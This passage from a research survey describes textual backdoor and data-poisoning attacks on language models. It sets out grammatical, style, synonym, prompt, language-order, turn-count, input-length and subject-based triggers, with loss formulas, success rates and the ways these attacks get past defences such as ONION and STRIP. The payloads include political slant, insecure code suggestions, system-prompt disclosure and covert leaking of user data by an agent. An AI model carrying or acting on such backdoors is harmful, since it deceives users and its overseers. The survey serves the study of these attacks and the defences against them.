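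In the study's most quoted test, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned reviews with 160 untouched ones and asked three annotators to mark each as human-written or machine-altered, taking the majority verdict. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of poisoned reviews the annotators caught with the share of their "machine-altered" labels that were correct, and is 100 when both are perfect. The score was 86.8 for inserted sentences, 72.5 for inserted words and 9.9 for the grammatical trigger, so the annotators missed nearly all of the reviews paraphrased to carry it. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, did not expose the paraphrases either. They averaged 187, against 224 for untouched reviews and 302 for reviews with inserted words.

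Those annotators, however, judged one sentence at a time and were not asked to look for a pattern across the collection. The film review training set has 6,920 sentences. At a natural rate of 0.01%, about one of them has the trigger template, and poisoning 20% of the set adds nearly 1,400 more. Anyone who sorted the sentences by grammar would find the anomaly immediately. Qi and colleagues instead tried ONION, a filter that deletes odd words, which lowered the success of the grammatical trigger by less than 1.2 points on average, compared with more than 40 for each of the insertion attacks. Translating every input into Chinese and back roughly halved the success of inserted triggers on BERT but left the grammatical one at 91.6%.

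Paraphrasing has drawbacks that insertion doesn't. It can slightly change the meaning, as when a review that called a documentary "interesting and fun" came out calling it "interesting and funny". Some texts also can't be made to fit the trigger's template. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short product review with no grammatical subject, which an attacker can't recast into a template that needs one. Chapagain and colleagues left the IMDB and Yelp review sets out of their experiments because SCPN could not handle them.

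### Style and synonyms

Style is a less precise notion than grammar. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat it as the patterns of word choice and sentence construction that are independent of meaning, which makes it irrelevant to most classification tasks. A negative review, for example, can be written in the style of the Bible or of a tweet. Their attack uses an existing tool that paraphrases a sentence into neutral prose and then rewrites it in a chosen style. They used five styles, those of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics. The attacker tests how easily the victim model can learn to tell sentences rewritten in each style from the originals, and chooses the most distinguishable style as the trigger.

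Because a style is more diffuse than a word, Qi and colleagues gave the model extra help in learning it. The training loss becomes

L = L_t + L_a

where L_t measures error on the real task and L_a measures error on a side task, deciding whether each training example is poisoned. Only an attacker who runs the training can add the second term. Success exceeded 90% in almost every combination of three tasks and three models, slightly below the insertion attacks when there was no defence and well above them when there was one.

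There is reason to treat those rates with caution, because in the same study Qi and colleagues restyled film reviews to fool models with no backdoor and succeeded on 91% to 96% of them. That attacker could try many styles and rewrites for each review, whereas a backdoor uses a single fixed style, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the result shows that restyling alone can fool an unpoisoned classifier. Shen and colleagues also suspect that uncontrolled restyling sometimes changes the correct answer. If the rewrite turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that labels it positive is right, but the attacker still counts a success.

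To measure how much meaning the restyling loses, Zheng and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists before and after poisoning, with a score of 1 meaning no change. Biblical style scored 0.85 on film reviews, 0.68 on product reviews and 0.75 on questions about a passage. Inserting one rare word scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.94. In one product review, a buyer loved the item and planned to order another, but the biblical version left out the plan to reorder. The attack also reduced the accuracy of the smallest model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 96% to 59% on clean film reviews. Their larger models had no such drop.

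*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) acknowledges that distinct styles, such as the Bible's, may make more effective triggers than milder ones but are easier to spot as outliers. It also acknowledges that text written by a language model can stand out in some settings because its grammar is too good. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) is another early style-based attack, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) studies style triggers for large language models.

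The third attack from Qi's group keeps the sentence structure and replaces words with synonyms. In *Turn the Combination Lock*, Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021) compare each word to a dial on a combination lock. The model responds to the combination of synonyms rather than to any particular one.

A simple version of this fails. If the attacker always replaces words with their rarest synonyms, success ranges from 27% to 71%, depending on the model and the task. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a second network, which they call a trigger inserter, together with the victim model, so that the inserter learns which swaps the victim responds to. Suppose the word in position j has the embedding w_j, and one of its possible substitutes has the embedding s_k. The inserter chooses that substitute with a probability proportional to

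exp((s_k − w_j) · q_j)

where q_j is a list of numbers that the inserter learns for that position. The difference s_k − w_j is the direction in which the swap moves the word's representation, and the inserter favours swaps that move it along q_j. The model can then learn from many small shifts spread over the sentence, none of which looks strange by itself.

The learned version succeeded between 97.1% and 99.6% of the time on film reviews, offensive posts and news. ONION lowered these rates by at most 4.5 points, while on film reviews it cut the success rate of Kurita and colleagues' rare-word attack from 100% to about 20% or less. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) tried a different defence, which looks for words that contribute too much to a prediction, and lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.7 points. The paper suggests that this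 is because synonyms usually fit their context and so are hard to spot.

The substitutes come from a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning, and they keep the original part of speech. Even so, in one film review the method replaced "on" with "around" in the phrase "gags on its own gore." Clean accuracy on film reviews fell by about two points. As with the style attack, the attacker must control training, because the inserter and the victim model are trained together. The method also freezes the victim's word embeddings, which further limits where an attacker can use it.

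### The wording of the prompt

All three attacks attach wrong labels to the poisoned examples, and someone checking the data might notice a positive label on a bad review. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProAttack, a clean-label attack that keeps the labels correct and also leaves the text itself unchanged. It targets models that receive each text wrapped in a prompt, such as a question about the sentence's sentiment with a blank for the answer. The attacker wraps some of the positive reviews in one wording of the question and all the other reviews, positive and negative, in another. Because the first wording appears only with positive reviews in training, the model later classifies a negative review wrapped in it as positive.

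This worked at least 99% of the time on the same three kinds of text with two sizes of BERT, and clean accuracy was at most 0.3 points below that of a model trained with an ordinary prompt. An older clean-label method, which rewrites texts by translating them into another language and back, worked 80% of the time on film reviews and 72% of the time on news with the smaller BERT.

By a strict definition, ProAttack's trigger is lexical, since it is a fixed phrase. Unlike a nonsense word, it raises no suspicion, because readers expect a question where it appears. The attack does not change the text's meaning, but it only works where texts come wrapped in a prompt and the attacker can influence the prompt's wording. It is also imprecise. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) reports that parts of the trigger wording, or a similar question, can set off the backdoor too, and that such questions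 are common in the task. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with trigger sentences, but it is worse here because ordinary users of a sentiment classifier ask about sentiment.

### Several languages in a fixed order

Zheng and colleagues wanted a trigger that works on any text without changing its meaning. Their attack divides the input into parts, such as paragraphs, and translates each into a different language in a chosen order, such as Chinese, then English, then German. The training data pairs these poisoned examples with the target output. It also includes clean examples written entirely in one of the languages, with their normal outputs, so that the model does not learn to react to German alone.

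They tested the attack on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, poisoning 5% of the training data. The attack succeeded every time on film reviews and product ratings, and 91% to 100% of the time on the harder task of answering questions about a passage. On that task, with the largest model, a rare-word trigger worked 67% of the time and a biblical-style trigger 56%.

Zheng and colleagues altered the triggered inputs to find out what the model had learned. Using a different translation program changed the exact words, but the attack still worked every time. It never worked when they replaced one of the languages with another, removed one, or swapped two. The backdoor therefore depended on which languages appeared and in what order, rather than on the wording. Four patterns of two or three languages worked about equally well.

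The poisoned texts keep their meaning better than restyled texts do, scoring between 0.91 and 0.97 on the same similarity measure. Zheng and colleagues also report low perplexity for them, but they translated everything into English before measuring it, so the figure is a poor guide to how odd the texts look. A film review that changes language twice would surprise most readers. The attack makes more sense in multilingual services, where people mix languages, for instance by giving instructions in one and pasting material in another. The attack also can't be used directly on very short texts, which the attacker has to pad before dividing.

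### Turn number and input length

Two papers from 2026 describe attacks that don't change the wording, grammar or language of the input. Before each reply from a chat model, software joins all the messages so far into one long text and adds markers that show who is speaking and where each message begins. Developers treat these markers as formatting, but the model can use them to tell how far the conversation has gone. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of turns as the trigger. Its backdoored models give normal replies for the first eight turns and the attacker's reply from the ninth onwards, whatever the user writes.

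The attacker here does not poison the training data at all. Lu and colleagues imagine a contractor or a compromised software supplier who alters the code that computes the loss during fine-tuning. The dataset on disk stays clean, so inspecting it reveals nothing. While training runs, the altered code looks at each turn's position and swaps in the attacker's reply at the chosen turns. It then minimises

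L = L_clean + λ₁ L_punish + λ₂ L_poison + λ₃ L_entropy

L_poison trains the model to give the attacker's reply at the target turns, and L_clean trains it to give the normal reply everywhere else. L_punish lowers the probability the model assigns to the attacker's words at the wrong turns. L_entropy spreads the model's internal activity more evenly, so that later pruning or fine-tuning is less likely to remove the backdoor. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

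Across four open models, the backdoor fired on 98.1% of target turns, and the models avoided the attacker's reply on 99.96% of the others. On two collections of conversations that the models had not trained on, the figures were 91.7% and 98.9%. The payload can be subtle enough that a user might mistake it for ordinary poor quality. In one variant, the models gave relevant but thin one-sentence answers from the ninth turn on, and GPT-4, used as a judge, scored these replies two to three points lower out of ten than a clean model's.

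Late turns usually come in long conversations, so the model could have learned to respond to length instead of the turn number. Lu and colleagues tested one of the models and found that, at least in this model, the trigger was the turn. At the ninth turn, the attack worked between 96.9% and 98.6% of the time, whether the conversation so far averaged 1,842 tokens or 3,885. At the eighth turn, with 3,842 tokens, the model replied normally 99.8% of the time.

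*MetaBackdoor*, which researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo released in May 2026, uses the length of the input as a trigger. The attack exploits how language models keep track of word order. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, compares tokens in a way that does not by itself account for their order, so developers build in information about position. Without it, the model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Many open models encode position so that the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. A longer input contains larger distances, so its length leaves a trace inside the model even though no word expresses it.

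The researchers defined three versions of the trigger in terms of L(x), the number of tokens in input x, and τ, a length the attacker chooses. To poison the data, they took news articles that already had the right length, or generated coherent ones that did, and changed the topic labels. They avoided padding or cutting texts because either could give the model another clue. All three versions worked every time on two open models, Qwen-3 and Phi-4. One practical difficulty is that training data contains many harmless texts of the right length with correct labels, so the researchers mixed in up to 100 of them.

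| Version | Fires when | Success with 20 conflicting examples | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | L(x) ≥ τ | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Band | τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂ | 98.1% | 86.7% |
| Exact | L(x) = τ | 96.9% | 78.1% |

The threshold version holds up best because it covers more lengths and is less affected by a few contradictions. With only 90 poisoned examples, its success rate averaged 91.4%, although it varied by about 8.5 points, and it levelled off near 100% once poisoned examples made up about 5% of the data. The baseline is higher than usual because there are four topics, so a clean model already gives the target label to about a quarter of the articles.

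In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, once the input reached 64 tokens. The model learned this threshold only approximately, revealing the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time from 67 tokens up. It also revealed prompts it had never seen in training, so it had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given.

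Three experiments tested how a model with a trigger threshold of 90 tokens measures length. In the first, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every number, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, had no effect, and the model gave the target label 24.2% of the time in each case, about the rate expected by chance. Spacing the numbers out raised the rate to 81.7% when consecutive tokens were two positions apart and to 100% when they were three apart. These results fit a trigger that depends on the distance between the first and last tokens, which is 89 positions in a normal 90-token text. At double spacing, a text needs about 46 tokens to span that distance, so some of the texts were too short. At triple spacing, even a 30-token text spans 87 positions, which is close enough to trigger the model if the threshold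 is not sharp.

The second experiment added 50 blank tokens to a 50-token text and told the model to ignore them. The rate stayed at 26.7%, the same as without the blanks, so the size of the input was not the trigger. In the third, the researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell long inputs from short ones. In a clean model, the classifiers became less reliable in the later layers, as the network identified the article's topic. In the backdoored model, they stayed perfect through the last layer. The first two experiments are strong evidence that the signal lies in the distances between the tokens the model attends to, because they changed the positions while keeping the words fixed. However, they cover only one model and one version of the trigger.

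Further training weakened this backdoor but did not remove it. The researchers planted the version that reveals the prompt while training the model on a coding dataset, then fine-tuned the model on news classification. The model still revealed the prompt in about 40% of triggered cases, and its accuracy on the news task was normal. Length and turn number also differ from the other triggers because a user can meet the condition just by continuing a conversation.

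### Testing for a form once its kind is known

All of these triggers are surface patterns. A parser can find the rare sentence template, a language detector can find the Chinese-English-German sequence, and a program that counts tokens or turns can find length and turn triggers. A defender could train a classifier to recognise biblical style, since the attacker selects a style that is easy to recognise. Synonym substitution is the hardest to classify. The altered sentence means much the same as the original, so the trigger isn't its meaning, but no ready-made tool would separate the attacker's choice of synonyms from an ordinary writer's. A defender would probably have to train a detector on examples of the attack.

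Three of the studies tried a defence designed for their own trigger, and each worked to some extent.

| Trigger | Defence | Success before and after | Cost on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sentence pattern, film reviews, BERT | Paraphrase every input into a common pattern | 98.2% to 62.0% | Accuracy down 11.7 points |
| Language order, film reviews, eight-billion-parameter model | Translate everything into one language | 100% to 35.5% | Accuracy down 1 point |
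| Turn number, four models | Replace the markers and layout of the conversation | 96% or more to under 5% | Score on a general knowledge test nearly halved |

Translation required few resources but was only partly effective, and Zheng and colleagues think that machine-translated text has its own patterns of wording, which may also serve as a cue. Replacing only the speaker labels hardly affected the turn trigger, which suggests that the model relied on the layout as a whole. Replacing the full layout hurt clean models just as badly, since they had not learned the new format.

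These researchers knew which feature of the text to disrupt, but a defender who doesn't must rely on general defenses. *MetaBackdoor* tested three. ONION, at its most aggressive setting, cut attack success from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. BAIT, which searches for outputs that a model is suspiciously likely to produce, did not detect the backdoor. STRIP, which mixes an input with unrelated texts and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, detected it only because the mixing added about 60 tokens. This pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past the threshold of 90, and the model then gave the same answer almost every time. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked much like a clean one. *MetaBackdoor* also suggests a simple test for length triggers: giving the model similar texts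 at several lengths and looking for a sudden change in its answers.

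## The view that a trigger is a subject or a meaning

A rare word or a sentence in biblical style works as a trigger only if someone puts it into the model's input. An attacker who uses the model personally, for example to get spam past a filter, can do this. But such a trigger won't help an attacker who wants to change what a chatbot tells other people about a politician, because those people type their own questions and won't include it. This attacker needs a trigger that users supply unprompted, and the obvious choice is the politician as a subject.

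Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, argue that a model is useful for propaganda only if it slants any article that mentions the target, including articles the attacker has never seen. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, add that a jailbreak serves only people who set out to misuse a model, while slanted answers reach its far more numerous ordinary users. They also consider a dishonest developer, who could give the chatbot a hidden instruction to be biased. Users sometimes extract such instructions, and reviewers can find them in logs, so the developer would be less likely to be caught if the bias were trained into the weights.

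On this view, attackers with these aims will choose triggers that occur naturally, and the model learns to respond to the subject itself, whatever words people use for it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### Insecure code for one project

Autocompletion tools for programmers predict the next piece of code as they type. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two such tools on 2,800 popular public code projects. They then trained the tools to suggest insecure options where a programmer has to make a security choice. One was ECB, an old encryption method that scrambles identical blocks of data in the same way and so reveals patterns in the original.

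In the simpler version of the attack, the trigger is the choice of an encryption method, and the tool recommends ECB to anyone about to make that choice. The targeted version also requires the file to belong to a particular project or developer. Schuster and colleagues looked for text that appears near the top of many of the target's files and almost nowhere else, such as an author's name or the name of one of the project's own modules. They then made training files that contained the insecure option if the identifying text was present and a secure option if it was absent. The secure examples serve the same purpose as the negative examples in the composite attack.

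They tried this on three real projects, fine-tuning one of the tools directly on the altered files. In those projects, the attack raised the probability the tool gave the insecure option from 2.4%–6% to 98.2%–100%. In the few files they checked from other projects, the probability fell from 5.2%–12.4% to below 1%, so the tool's suggestions there became safer. In a larger test, ECB, an insecure encryption mode, became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted project and almost never in others.

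The target here is a person or a team, but the tool recognises them by a string. Schuster and colleagues checked by hand that the tool responded to a module's name in lines of code that were not in the poisoned files. It had therefore learned to respond to the name and not only to the exact lines, but a text search would still find every file that contains the name. They also tested the attack on the same files they had taken the identifying text from. The attack's success on future code depends on the developers continuing to use that text.

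### Slanting whatever mentions a name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attack they call spinning on models that summarise, translate or continue a text. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can produce a flattering one that is still accurate. A sentiment classifier that changes the label of a negative review, however, makes an error.

The main difficulty is training data. An attacker who wants flattering summaries of articles about a new politician would have to write them by hand. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead connect the summariser to a second model that rates sentiment, and use its ratings to adjust the summariser during training. A summariser produces probabilities for many possible words before it settles on a sentence, so they give the second model a blend of those words at each position, weighted by probability. Let x be an ordinary article and x* the same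 article with the trigger name in it. The training loss is

α L_sum(x) + (1 − α) L_spin(x*) + (1/c) [α L_sum(x*) + (1 − α) L_opp(x)]

L_sum measures the error in the summary. L_spin is low when the summary has the slant the attacker wants, and L_opp is low when the summary has the opposite slant. The bracketed terms keep triggered summaries accurate and discourage the slant in all others. The number α balances accuracy against slant, and c reduces the weight of the bracketed terms. To make x*, the researchers picked a name that appeared in both the article and its reference summary and replaced it with the trigger name throughout.

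On BBC news articles, an ordinary model wrote positive summaries 41.2% of the time. The spun model did so 40.3% of the time without the trigger and 65.3% of the time with it. Its score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Some articles can't be spun because no summary of them could be both coherent and positive.

The trigger's rarity made no consistent difference, although rarity matters a lot for inserted strings. About 70% of summaries were positive with "Mercedes", a common word in the news articles, and with "Mozilla", a rare one. The share was 68% with an invented person's name, but only about 50% with "United Nations" and "Studebaker". A model that someone else trained on a dataset containing the spun model's summaries also had the slant, though a weaker one, and wrote positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger appeared.

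In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether a trigger learned in a few tasks would spread to others. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks at once so that it can follow instructions for new ones. Their main trigger was "James Bond", and they poisoned five of ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting abusive text. They then tested the model on 13 tasks it had not been trained on, using negative texts with existing names replaced by the trigger.

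With 100 wrongly labelled examples, a model with three billion parameters classified 92.8% of texts with the trigger as positive. With 100 correctly labelled examples the figure was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. Even an insult, "this talentless actor", worked as a trigger for positive labels. In a broader version of the attack, the trigger disrupted tasks of any kind, including question answering and title writing. The poisoned model's replies to texts with the trigger averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model.

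To choose the poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues approximated the language model with a much simpler one that only counts words and phrases. The simple model gives a text the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the number of times a phrase occurs and each w is how strongly that phrase counts as positive. Training on a text with a positive label raises the weight of the trigger phrase in proportion to

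x_T / (1 + eˢ)

where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs. The increase is largest when the text repeats the trigger and otherwise reads as negative. Choosing examples this way beat random choice on the abuse-detection tasks, 70.7% to 37.7%, but lost on the sentiment tasks, 69.2% to 83.8%. A method that treats the trigger as a phrase to count can therefore plant an effective backdoor, which is a reason to doubt that the model needs any idea of who James Bond is.

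*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an earlier attack on the same phrase, "James Bond". The researchers typically used between one and 50 poisoned examples, none of which shared any words with the phrase. The sentiment model still learned to treat texts containing "James Bond" as positive. A developer who searched the training data for the name would not find these examples.

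### An unseen instruction attached to a topic

Yan and colleagues came closer to a trigger defined by its subject. In Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker describes two things in ordinary language. The trigger scenario is a kind of request, such as any that involves discussing Joe Biden. The virtual prompt is an instruction, such as to describe him negatively. When someone asks the backdoored model to analyse Biden's health care plan, it should answer as if the instruction were part of the question, although nobody has typed it. If X_t is the set of requests that fit the scenario, p is the virtual prompt and ⊕ means joining two texts, the model M should behave as follows:

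M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x is in X_t

M(x) = response to x, otherwise

An attacker cannot list every possible question about Biden, so they supply a sample and rely on the model to generalise from it. To build the sample, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied requests about the topic. They attached the virtual prompt to each request and gave the result to a stronger "teacher" model, which wrote a slanted reply. They then removed the virtual prompt and paired the original request with the slanted reply. The finished training data contains ordinary requests about Biden and replies that all lean the same way, without ever stating the scenario or the instruction. The model learns the rule that connects the requests to the replies.

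Yan and colleagues say that "targeted poisoning" is the stricter name for an attack with this kind of subject trigger, and that they use "backdoor" loosely. They distinguish the attack from most backdoor attacks because its trigger is part of the core meaning of the input.

They tested the method on Alpaca, an open model fine-tuned on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and replies, and swapped some of those pairs for poisoned ones. For each topic they wrote 200 test requests and limited how closely the wording could match the training requests. ChatGPT rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic.

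With 52 poisoned pairs, or 0.1% of the data, the share of answers about Biden that were negative rose from 0% to 40%. With half as many pairs, it rose to 26%. With 520 pairs, or 1% of the data, it reached 44.5%, and doubling the number of pairs to 1,040 did not raise it further. Yan and colleagues think it stopped rising because of the test requests, some of which leave little room for criticism, such as a request to introduce Biden's main achievements.

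| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Clean model with the instruction added openly | Backdoored model, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The backdoor was more effective than openly adding the instruction because Alpaca was not very good at following such instructions. The backdoored model had learned from the replies of the teacher, which followed them better. Its figures are close to the 44%, 76.5% and 34% that the teacher scored when given the instruction openly. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest topic to shift because the pretraining data already contained a lot about it, while OpenAI was a fairly recent subject.

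The poisoned requests had to be about the topic for the attack to work. When the researchers attached the same instruction to random requests and trained on the resulting replies, only 10.5% of answers about Biden were negative. Alpaca's original data mentioned Biden in only seven instructions, and adding clean examples about him weakened the attack. When poison made up 0.5% of the data, adding as many clean examples as poisoned ones cut negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut them to 13%. A developer could protect a few topics this way, but would have to guess which topics an attacker might choose.

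The slant lowered the quality of answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge, while scores for answers to general requests barely changed. Users may not notice the drop. Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without checking outside sources.

### Choosing the user instead of the topic

Some attackers may care more about who is using the model than about what it says on a topic. Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, targets users by profession or situation. The attacker publishes a model tuned for a specialist audience, such as livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, or students of AI. The model is an agent that can use tools such as web search and a store of past conversations. Once triggered, it looks up stored information about the user and sends it to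 the attacker in what appears to be a routine search.

The triggers are combinations of terms that are much more common in the audience's documents than on the web in general and that tend to occur together. One trigger for students combines "backprop", short for backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, with "assignment". In tests on three models, the backdoor activated at least 94.3% of the time with one term and at least 97.9% with five. On 5,000 general questions, single-term triggers fired by mistake about 1% of the time, and combinations of two or more terms did so 0.3% of the time or less.

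General questions are an easy test, since few of them concern livestreaming or dementia. Harder tests would use questions from the intended audience that lack the terms, or questions that contain the terms for some other reason. For example, one medical trigger pairs "memory" with "care", and both words could appear in a question about cleaning a memory-foam mattress. The training data also included clean queries that matched the triggered ones but lacked the trigger terms, which would encourage the model to rely on the terms rather than on the audience's general concerns.

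*You Are the Trigger* describes an attack on a single person. The attacker alters a speech-recognition model so that it transcribes everyone normally except the target, who sets off the backdoor by speaking. The model can then replace the target's words with a fixed phrase, reverse their meaning or add an instruction that an AI agent might later carry out.

The trigger is the sound of the target's voice, whatever the person says, and nothing in the transcript shows who was speaking. The researchers first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then trained it on altered transcripts of the target's speech, using two minutes of real recordings and additional cloned speech. When the main target, the actor Judi Dench, was speaking, Whisper-medium replaced the transcript for 90.2% of clips it had not trained on. It did the same for 1.7% of clips of other people. With four other actors as targets,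 the success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. The backdoor was more likely to fire by mistake on similar voices. When the target was Naomi Watts, it fired on up to 10.9% of clips from the speakers whose voices were closest to hers.

One defence they tested shows that the model was responding to the voice. They transcribed two targets' speech and generated the same words in a different voice. The backdoor then fired less than 1% of the time, although an attacker who also trained the model on converted speech could restore much of its success. Speaker-recognition software can identify a voice without understanding the words, so this trigger is closer to a structural trigger than to a meaning-based one. The attack strengthens the case that victims can supply a trigger without knowing it, but it has no bearing on whether models can learn to respond to a subject.

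### A name is also a word

The attacks on named targets may not be triggered by meaning either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a trigger "semantic" if it is a naturally occurring word, such as the name of a person or organisation, rather than a meaningless string. "Twitter" fits this definition because people use the word, even if the model has learned nothing about the company. Under a stricter definition, it is a lexical trigger that is also a common word.

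Their way of making training examples also favours the word as the trigger. Swapping the trigger name into an article about somebody else leaves the rest of the article unchanged, so the name is the only thing the triggered articles reliably share. Wan and colleagues used the same kind of replacement. Yan and colleagues' requests really are about Biden, but a model could still score well on their test by responding only to the string "Biden".

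The difference between a word and a subject may not matter to an attacker, since most users who ask about Biden will also type his name, but it should matter to a defender. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose detecting spinning by inserting candidate names into ordinary texts, one at a time, and measuring how much the output changes. Using 40 company names, they correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger. But their method only works for triggers that a tester can list and insert into a text, which rules out a subject that people can raise in countless ways.

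Two checks would help settle what a model has learned. The tester can raise the subject without the keyword, for example by asking how well the forty-sixth US president handled inflation. The tester can also use the keyword in an unrelated sense, for example by asking for a menu for a café whose owner is named Biden.

| Fires on the subject without the keyword? | Fires on the keyword in an unrelated sense? | What the model has probably learned |
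|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The word |
| Yes | No | The subject |
| Yes | Yes | The word and things associated with it |
| No | No | The word, but only in contexts like those in the poisoned data |

Both checks need a clean model for comparison, because clean models can also be biased. For example, 35.5% of the clean Alpaca model's answers about Donald Trump were negative. The tester should also ask about closely related subjects. If a backdoor aimed at Joe Biden, the forty-sixth president, also fires on questions about the forty-fifth, the model has learned a trigger broader than Biden.

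None of these studies reports either check for a named target. Yan and colleagues did test nine related topics for each target. The backdoor aimed at Biden raised negative answers about Kamala Harris from 0% to 1.5% and about Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to its rival DeepMind, where negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. These results show that the backdoor is narrow, but not whether its trigger is the word or the subject, because a model that responds to the string "Biden" and a model that responds to the man would both answer normally about Harris.

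Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found one hint that a backdoor can extend beyond its trigger word. When they ran their detection method, a model spun on "Twitter" also reacted unusually strongly to "Facebook", which they attribute to the similar meanings of the two names. A simple string match would not explain this. But Facebook is a different company, so the reaction doesn't show that the model had learned the subject of Twitter. The evidence is also limited to a single pair of names, which the researchers noticed while testing something else.

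The objection is weaker when the trigger has no obvious keyword, as with news of events after a model's training date. Das and colleagues have compared topics with tokens directly. Yan and colleagues also ran two experiments without a named target. In one, they trained the model to add a harmless extra line when asked for Python code. With 1% of the data poisoned, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3% of answers to Java problems. Python code has a recognisable form, though, so the model may have been responding to how the problems looked.

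In the other experiment, the scenario was any problem that requires reasoning, and the hidden instruction was a helpful one, to think step by step. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and the replies became more than three times as long. No single word identifies a mathematics problem, so this is the study's best evidence that a model can learn a trigger that no short list of words would capture. However, the training and test problems came from the same collection, so the model could have learned that collection's style instead.

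## Can poisoned text be spotted by reading it?

An attacker who uses a rare word as a trigger usually has to put it into the training data and later into the model's input, so a defender has two chances to notice it. Whoever trains the model can screen the training data and drop or edit suspicious examples, and whoever runs the finished model can screen each input before the model processes it. Users who download a model's weights can only screen inputs, because they never see the training data.

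Screening should catch triggers that are surface patterns once the tools are good enough, but a trigger can also be a subject, such as shipwrecks. A poisoned text about shipwrecks looks much like any other text on the subject, so reading it may reveal nothing. Most screening methods assume that the trigger leaves one of three signs: words that don't fit their sentence, predictions that hardly change when the defender alters the input, or training examples that the model represents differently from the rest.

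### Words that do not fit

ONION, the filter that failed against the grammar and length triggers, looks for words that don't fit. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed it after noticing that almost all published text attacks inserted a word or sentence unrelated to the text around it. The filter deletes each word of an input in turn and uses a language model, GPT-2, to measure how the perplexity changes. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without the i-th word, that word's suspicion score is

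fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means that the text reads more naturally without the word. The filter removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model. The defender uses clean examples to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

The table applies the formula to three sentences. All the numbers are invented, and the threshold is 50.

| Input | p₀ | Highest-scoring word | Perplexity without it | Score |
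|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jokes fall zorv flat because the plot is thin. | 310 | zorv | 95 | 215 |
| Because the plot is thin, the jokes fall flat. | 90 | flat | 84 | 6 |
| The lifeboat scenes fall flat because the plot is thin. | 130 | lifeboat | 98 | 32 |

The filter removes only "zorv". Deleting a word from the second sentence would leave its clauses in the same order, so a grammatical trigger would survive. A threshold of 30 would remove "lifeboat" from the third sentence, but a longer review of the same film would refer to the ship in many ways, and no single deletion would change its topic.

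Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles, against five attacks that insert words or sentences. It lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. When the trigger was one rare word in a film review, success against BERT fell from 100% to 38%. The backdoor worked every time ONION missed the trigger word, and 18% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it deleted were harmless. In one review, it deleted the word "screen" along with the trigger "mn". Such mistakes did little damage because a classifier can usually judge a review with a word missing.

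ONION can also catch common words, because a common word in the wrong place disrupts a sentence. When attackers inserted common words at random places in film reviews, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 39%. Whole sentences are harder to catch. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, the success rate fell only from 100% to 76%.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, found a wider gap between word and sentence triggers on three sets of longer reviews. Between 3% and 8% of reviews with a rare trigger word got past ONION, compared with at least 99% of those with a trigger sentence. A fluent sentence barely changes the perplexity, and deleting one of its words leaves the others in place. ONION also did worse on toxic posts, where 28% of rare-word triggers got through in one dataset and 52% in another. Insults are often unusual words, so ONION deletes them, and the classifier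 then labels the post harmless, as the attacker intended.

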